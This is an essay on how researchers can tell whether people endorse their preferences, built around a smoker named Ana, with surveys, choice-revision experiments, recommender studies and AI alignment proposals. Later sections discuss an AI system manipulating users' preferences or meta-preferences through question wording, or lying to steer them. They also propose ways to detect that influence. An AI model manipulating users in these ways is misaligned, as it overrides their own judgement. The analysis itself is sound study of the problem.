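Even perfect measurements of preference strength wouldn't reveal whether people endorse their preferences. If response time depends only on the overall gap between two options, the contented Ana and the conflicted Ana will reach for a cigarette equally fast, because both have a gap of 1.39. If inner conflict slows people down, the conflicted Ana will take longer, and the method will assign her a weaker preference for smoking, even though she may have a powerful craving that she opposes. Her hesitation would be evidence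 of a competing motive, but it wouldn't show which motive she endorses. If she picks the reassuring answer in a second because she strongly craves reassurance, the fitted scores will give reassurance extra weight, even though it may be the preference she would most like to lose.

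## Asking people what they endorse and letting them revise

A researcher who suspects that Ana would like to stop wanting reassurance can ask her. Her answer can reveal things that counting cigarettes or thumbs-up ratings could not, but only if the researcher asks the right question and Ana is sincere and knows what she wants.

### Three questions about one cigarette

People can describe what they would choose, what they wish they wanted, and what they judge worth pursuing. The table gives a question of each kind, with answers Ana might give before dinner.

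| | Ordinary Tuesday | New Year's Eve with an old friend | Any evening, if cigarettes were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she would choose: "Will you smoke tonight?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What she wishes she wanted: "Would you like to feel like smoking tonight?" | No | Yes | No |
| What she judges worth pursuing: "All things considered, is it worth smoking tonight?" | No | No | Yes |

A smoker's wish about her desire to smoke can differ from her judgement of whether smoking is worthwhile. On New Year's Eve she is glad to want a cigarette, even though she judges that smoking isn't worthwhile. If cigarettes were harmless, she might see nothing wrong with smoking but still wish she didn't crave it, because she found the craving undignified. Under Frankfurt's account, a researcher would ask about her wish, and under Watson's 1975 account, about her judgement. A researcher who doesn't want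 to choose between the accounts should ask about both and record the answers separately.

Asking people what would make them happier is no substitute for asking what they endorse. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical decisions, such as one between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed about six. They compared the option people thought they would choose with the one they thought would make them happier. The answers matched 83 per cent of the time on average, but the figure ranged from below 50 to above 95 per cent depending on the decision, the people and the method. People were more likely to say that they would choose the higher-paying option than that it would make them happier.

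Someone who takes the better-paid job and expects to be less happy may be doing it to support her parents, and may fully endorse her choice. Or she may be seeking status and wish she didn't care about it. Family happiness and social status both helped explain people's choices in this survey, but researchers would need to ask another question to find out which of these motives people endorsed.

### Trade-offs and whole lives

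Economists have recently asked people about hypothetical choices on a much larger scale. For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million answers from 3,358 people about 126 aspects of life. Each person rated her level of an aspect, such as her health, from 0 to 100. She then chose between improvements of one to eight points in two aspects. The researchers assume that, apart from some random error, she picks the improvement worth more to her, where an improvement's worth is the number of points times the value to her of each point in that aspect.

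Suppose Ana would choose 2 more points of health over 6 more points of calm, but 7 more points of calm over 2 more points of health. A point of health is then worth between 3 and 3.5 points of calm to her.

Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect, while life satisfaction was valued only about twice as much as the average. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers distinguish preferences from desires and values, but they expect the differences to be small in their surveys. That expectation seems reasonable for children's health, since few parents would disown their concern for it. It is less convincing for social status, which ranked near the bottom. People might rank status low because they don't want it much, or because they want it and disapprove of wanting it.

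Some trade-offs are hard to observe without asking people about them. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026) surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries and found that the typical respondent would accept no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,272 choices from Americans who read pairs of stories about completed lives and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories covered work, family, income and death, and details such as income and age at death varied at random.

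Questions about whole lives are useful for studying endorsement because a cigarette in a story is much less tempting than one in the drawer. If Ana preferred the life of a non-smoker who died at 80 to the life of a smoker who died at 70, she would be judging from something like the cool moment that Watson favours. But she might just want the ten extra years. To learn what she thinks of smoking itself, the researcher would have to give both people the same age at death.

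Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the stories to OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and they estimate that it picked the majority's favourite in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. Using the model could make such surveys much cheaper. But it wouldn't help much with Ana, because the researchers can't show that the model reveals what a particular person prefers. Most people would probably rather not crave cigarettes, but that doesn't show that a contented smoker feels the same.

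### Showing people where they conflict with themselves

A survey usually records first thoughts. Researchers can learn more by pointing out a conflict between two of a person's answers and letting her change either.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They used six rules of consistent choice, including transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C) and property alpha (taking away options you didn't pick doesn't change your pick). For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent opted for the rule. To check that people weren't agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which only about 10 per cent accepted.

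Participants then chose between lotteries of a kind that often leads people to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the end, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and the lotteries she had picked. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

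People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. When they had accepted one of the opposite rules and broken it, they dropped the rule more often (35 per cent) than they changed their choices to fit it (20 per cent).

So people often accept a rule, break it, and decide that their choice was the mistake when they notice. But some of them may have been following whichever rule they were shown. In an online version with 500 people and one of the more complicated rules, participants changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and they changed them equally often to fit the opposite rule. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two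 of the six rules, transitivity and property alpha. Their experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for property alpha, with smaller effects. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the harder rules even when someone points them out.

People may also break a rule on purpose. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses the possibility that they consider their violations rational, in which case the rule may be a poor standard. Erna, who politely declines the last apple, breaks property alpha, and she would presumably make an exception to the rule rather than take the apple. Some of the conflicts that people left unresolved may be like hers, but others probably reflect fatigue. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last.

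A researcher could show Ana a similar screen, with a rule she has accepted ("I don't smoke on weeknights") next to a record of her last month. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake only if the person would correct it once she understood what the rule implies. Their participants could correct a lottery choice with a click, and nothing tempted them to change it back. But Ana could understand everything on the screen, reaffirm her rule, and still smoke on Tuesday. Her reaffirmation would still be informative, because she could have dropped the rule just as easily.

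### Recommending what people wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether a platform can use such answers. They had 898 people react to 52 news articles from social media and answer two questions about each: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained models that used a person's reactions to 42 of the articles to predict her answers to both questions about the other ten.

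In the main experiment, 6,488 new people received an article recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences, or chosen at random. The important comparison involves the 2,504 people for whom the two models would recommend different articles. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

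Of the people recommended an article they were predicted to actually want, 52 per cent chose to read it, compared with 40 per cent of those recommended one they were predicted to ideally want. Everyone then had to read their recommended article. On seven-point scales, readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52), but the "ideal" articles left them feeling better off (3.91 against 3.20) and more satisfied that they had spent their time well (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay about 19 per cent more a month for the "ideal" service, although nobody had to pay.

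The experiment shows that people's stated ideals predict something that their inclinations don't, but it is less clear that this is endorsement. Each person read one article and rated it straight away. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions because it sounds responsible may, for the same reason, say that the article left her better off. The word "ideally" is also ambiguous, since she may wish she found pensions interesting, or she may think the article is worth reading even if it is dull.

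### Correcting choices with preferences about preferences

Khambatta and colleagues built separate models of what people actually want and what they ideally want. Armstrong, in the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, proposes a way to combine the two using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how one makes decisions. An AI system would start with the preferences that best fit a person's choices and then correct for bias, counting something as a bias only if the person regards it as one. The system would need to learn which influences on her decisions she would rather be without, such as prejudice or worry, and which properties she would like her decisions to have, such as consistency over time.

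Ana's choices give smoking a lead of 1.39 over abstaining. Suppose she tells the system that her craving shouldn't count. If the craving contributes 2.39 to that lead, removing it puts abstaining ahead by 1. If it contributes only 1, smoking still leads by 0.39. Ana can't say how much the craving contributes, so a researcher would need to measure it in an experiment, with something like the drug that stops cravings.

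Armstrong assumes for simplicity that higher-order preferences override lower-order ones. For example, someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if that would make her less imaginative. Watson's question about authority applies here too, and Armstrong says it isn't clear how to weigh the levels against each other.

Preferences about preferences may also be needed to define manipulation. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people welcome some of the changes recommender systems make to their tastes. One earlier proposal was to penalise a system for changing tastes in ways that random recommendations wouldn't have. But that would also penalise it for helping someone learn to appreciate opera when they had always wanted to. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would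 like to like them, and would presumably be grateful for a system that made this happen. Ashton and Franklin conclude that nobody can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones without knowing what the user wants to want.

The proposed system would record what a user likes, whether she is glad to like it, what she wants to like in future, and which ways of being changed she accepts. It would predict how a recommendation would affect her tastes and ask for her consent before making it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her its guesses about her tastes, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her reject them.

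One could object that some methods are manipulative whatever the user wants. A system that lied to Ana about the effects of smoking to help her quit would be manipulating her, even though she wants to quit. Ashton and Franklin can partly accommodate this, because Ana can welcome a change and still object to the means. They also concede that a system could first change the meta-preference, which is a harder problem. It might persuade Ana that wanting to quit is prudish, and she would then welcome a stronger craving. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how easily a recommender could change them.

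### Asking for reasons instead of rankings

Ashton and Franklin later joined Zhi-Xuan and Carroll in arguing, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that AI developers shouldn't aim at people's preferences at all. They hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Ana may rank abstaining higher for her health and smoking higher for her friend's company, with no fixed rate of exchange between health and company. They suggest models that score each value separately and can leave some options unranked.

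They would have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as assistant or tutor. Developers would collect judgements about how a good assistant behaves and look for standards that everyone affected could agree to. This helps when a researcher isn't sure what Ana endorses. People might agree, for instance, that a good assistant reminds its user of a plan if she has asked it to, but doesn't hide her cigarettes. Still, a good assistant presumably helps people with what they care about, so someone has to find out what that is.

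*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) describes an interview in which the interviewer looks for what a person habitually pays attention to when she makes choices, such as opportunities to be honest with her friends. Someone who really pays attention to these opportunities can give recent examples, including ones she passed up, and can say when honesty would be out of place. The interviewer then asks whether she would be happy for a clone to do this for her, with the same results. A driver who watches the road only to avoid a crash would gladly hand over the job, while someone who sees honesty as part of friendship would want to do it herself.

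Edelman calls only the second kind of habit a value. Edelman calls a choice "meaningful" if a value guided the person's search for options, and would count only meaningful choices when working out what benefits people. If Janet takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children, her choice shows little about how she wants to live. It would show more if she had considered several ways of taking responsibility for her family and settled on this one.

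Such an interview might reveal that on New Year's Eve Ana was looking for a chance to sit with her friend without hurrying, and that she wouldn't send a clone to do that. An assistant could then help her find time for her friend without stocking the drawer. But the test seems to misjudge her wish to quit. She watches her smoking to stay healthy and would gladly let a clone do the resisting, so the test would count abstaining only as a means, although she endorses it. Edelman could answer that her health serves something she values, such as singing in the choir, and that the interviewer should keep asking until they reach it. Edelman admits that these interviews require people to be introspective and articulate, and that their answers are hard to verify.

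In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) include this approach in a wider programme of "thick models of value". These models would record why someone holds a value and how it relates to their other values. They would also restrict what can count as a value, as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. If Ana asked for help with her health, an assistant using such a model would work out whether she meant living as long as possible or having energy and enjoying herself, and apply the answer to situations she hadn't mentioned. Edelman and colleagues want companies and governments to use these models too. They argue that platforms currently translate a user's wish for meaningful connection into a count of daily users, which investors then translate into quarterly revenue.

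Edelman and colleagues object that an analyst who uses meta-preferences to sort good preferences from bad ones must bring in norms from elsewhere. Thick models also need outside norms, since somebody has to decide that love can be a value and that an addiction can't. Edelman and colleagues would rather have analysts state such assumptions openly than pretend to do without them. They say their approach is still mostly theoretical.

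### Answers that sound good

All these proposals depend on what people say, and Ana may say that she wants to quit because smokers are supposed to say so. In their 2025 survey, Benjamin and colleagues had people rate how likely someone would be to play down wanting each aspect of life for fear of looking bad. Aspects that are more respectable to want came out as more valuable, but respectability explained only 15 per cent of the variation. The result is reassuring about surveys of life in general, but less so about smoking, because almost everybody knows which answer other people approve of. Ana's answer would be more convincing if she gave it anonymously, and if she had also turned down a contract that penalised her for abstaining.

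Ana may also be unable to answer some questions. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) observes that people can tell which of two plates of nachos they like better without knowing how they reached that judgement. It recommends using people's own reports alongside records of their behaviour. Ana could be reliable about whether she wants to quit but not about why she smokes.

Choices can be just as misleading. In an example from *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Norma always splits a prize equally with her friend because she couldn't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. She secretly hopes that somebody else will step in and give her all of it. If she could choose that outcome, she would feel responsible for it and split the prize instead, so none of her choices can reveal what she hopes for. Asking her privately might reveal it, if she weren't too embarrassed to answer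 truthfully. Even then, the researcher would know only what Norma wants, and would still have to ask whether she approves of wanting it.

A sincere answer may also express an attitude that someone has merely absorbed, as Watson warned. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have told any interviewer that he ought to turn Jim in. An interviewer can test for this by asking the person to imagine each of their reasons gone, one at a time. The interviewer could ask Ana whether she would still want to quit smoking if her parents had never minded it, or if nobody would ever know. If her wish depends entirely on what other people think, she may not endorse it. The test is weaker when someone's upbringing also supplied all their reasons.

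### When the interview changes the answer

An interviewer may also create the attitude they set out to measure. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are the same. It concludes that asking about preferences is a way of influencing them.

The proposal distinguishes four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. For Ana, these might be her craving, her plan for a smoke-free weekend, her view of herself as a smoker, and the importance she places on health. Developers would track all four over time and estimate how the system's actions and design affect them. They would then look for designs that change a user's preferences only in acceptable ways, for example without manipulation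 and in ways the user endorses on reflection.

The problem is worse when an AI system conducts the interview. It can talk to Ana every day and learn which wording gets which answer, and the company that runs it may prefer one answer to another. It could ask her about quitting with "Do you want to give up one of your few pleasures?" or with "Do you want to go on obeying a craving?" Armstrong warns that a system could influence which meta-preferences people endorse just by choosing what to ask. A developer can't avoid this by using a neutral list of questions because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about, and anyone who selects a few must already have some idea of what matters.

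Armstrong suggests relying on data that the system could not have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. This would prevent that kind of manipulation, but the data reflects what she wanted then, and she may have learned something since.

Another precaution is to measure how much the interviews change people's answers. Suppose an assistant interviews 100 smokers every week for two months and leaves another 100 alone. Someone who doesn't know which smokers were interviewed then asks all 200 whether smoking is worth it. If 70 of those interviewed and 55 of the others say it isn't, the interviews have probably changed about 15 people's answers.

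That wouldn't show that the 15 were misled, because people sometimes discover what they think by talking about it. The researcher could check whether they keep their new opinion after the interviews stop. The researcher could also test whether an interviewer with the opposite slant can move them just as far the other way. If so, they probably had no settled opinion to discover.

### When her choices and her answers conflict

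Ana smokes on 80 evenings out of 100 but says smoking isn't worth it. Before deciding whether to trust her choices or her statement, a researcher can check whether the conflict goes away.

A sensible first step is to vary the setting. The researcher asks Ana at breakfast and at nine in the evening, alone and with her friend, and in words that favour quitting or smoking. They also watch what she does when the cigarettes are in the car instead of the kitchen. If her answer depends mainly on the wording, she may not have a settled view. If having to walk to the car stops her from smoking, brief cravings probably explain many of her cigarettes.

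The next step is to *give her information*, since some conflicts rest on a false belief. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) propose that people overestimate how much satisfaction a higher income will bring and therefore give income too much weight in their decisions. Someone who works long hours but says her family matters more might go home earlier if she learned this. Ana already knows what smoking does to her lungs, but she may not know how long a craving lasts after quitting. To avoid campaigning for quitting, the researcher should also tell her things that might count in favour of smoking, such as how many people who quit say they miss it.

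The researcher should then wait a few weeks and ask again. Benjamin and colleagues gave some people their 2012 survey twice, weeks or months apart, to see how much of the disagreement between answers was noise. At the second interview, the researcher could show Ana her smoking record next to her earlier answers and let her revise her plans, her opinion or neither, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could. The researcher could also use Ferreira's test and ask whether she would want to repeat particular evenings. She might want to repeat New Year's Eve but almost none of the others.

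If the conflict remains, the researcher should *report both* sides and the conditions under which they observed each. Ana's report might say that she smoked on 80 of 100 evenings. She said smoking wasn't worth it on ten out of ten mornings, but on only six out of ten evenings when asked at nine. Information about cravings changed neither her behaviour nor her opinion. Two months later, after looking at the whole record, she stood by her opinion and said she expected to go on smoking. An assistant could use her smoking record to predict when she will want a cigarette, and her answers to decide whether to offer help. Averaging the two into a single score would make her seem lukewarm about cigarettes, which would misrepresent both her craving and what she thinks of it.
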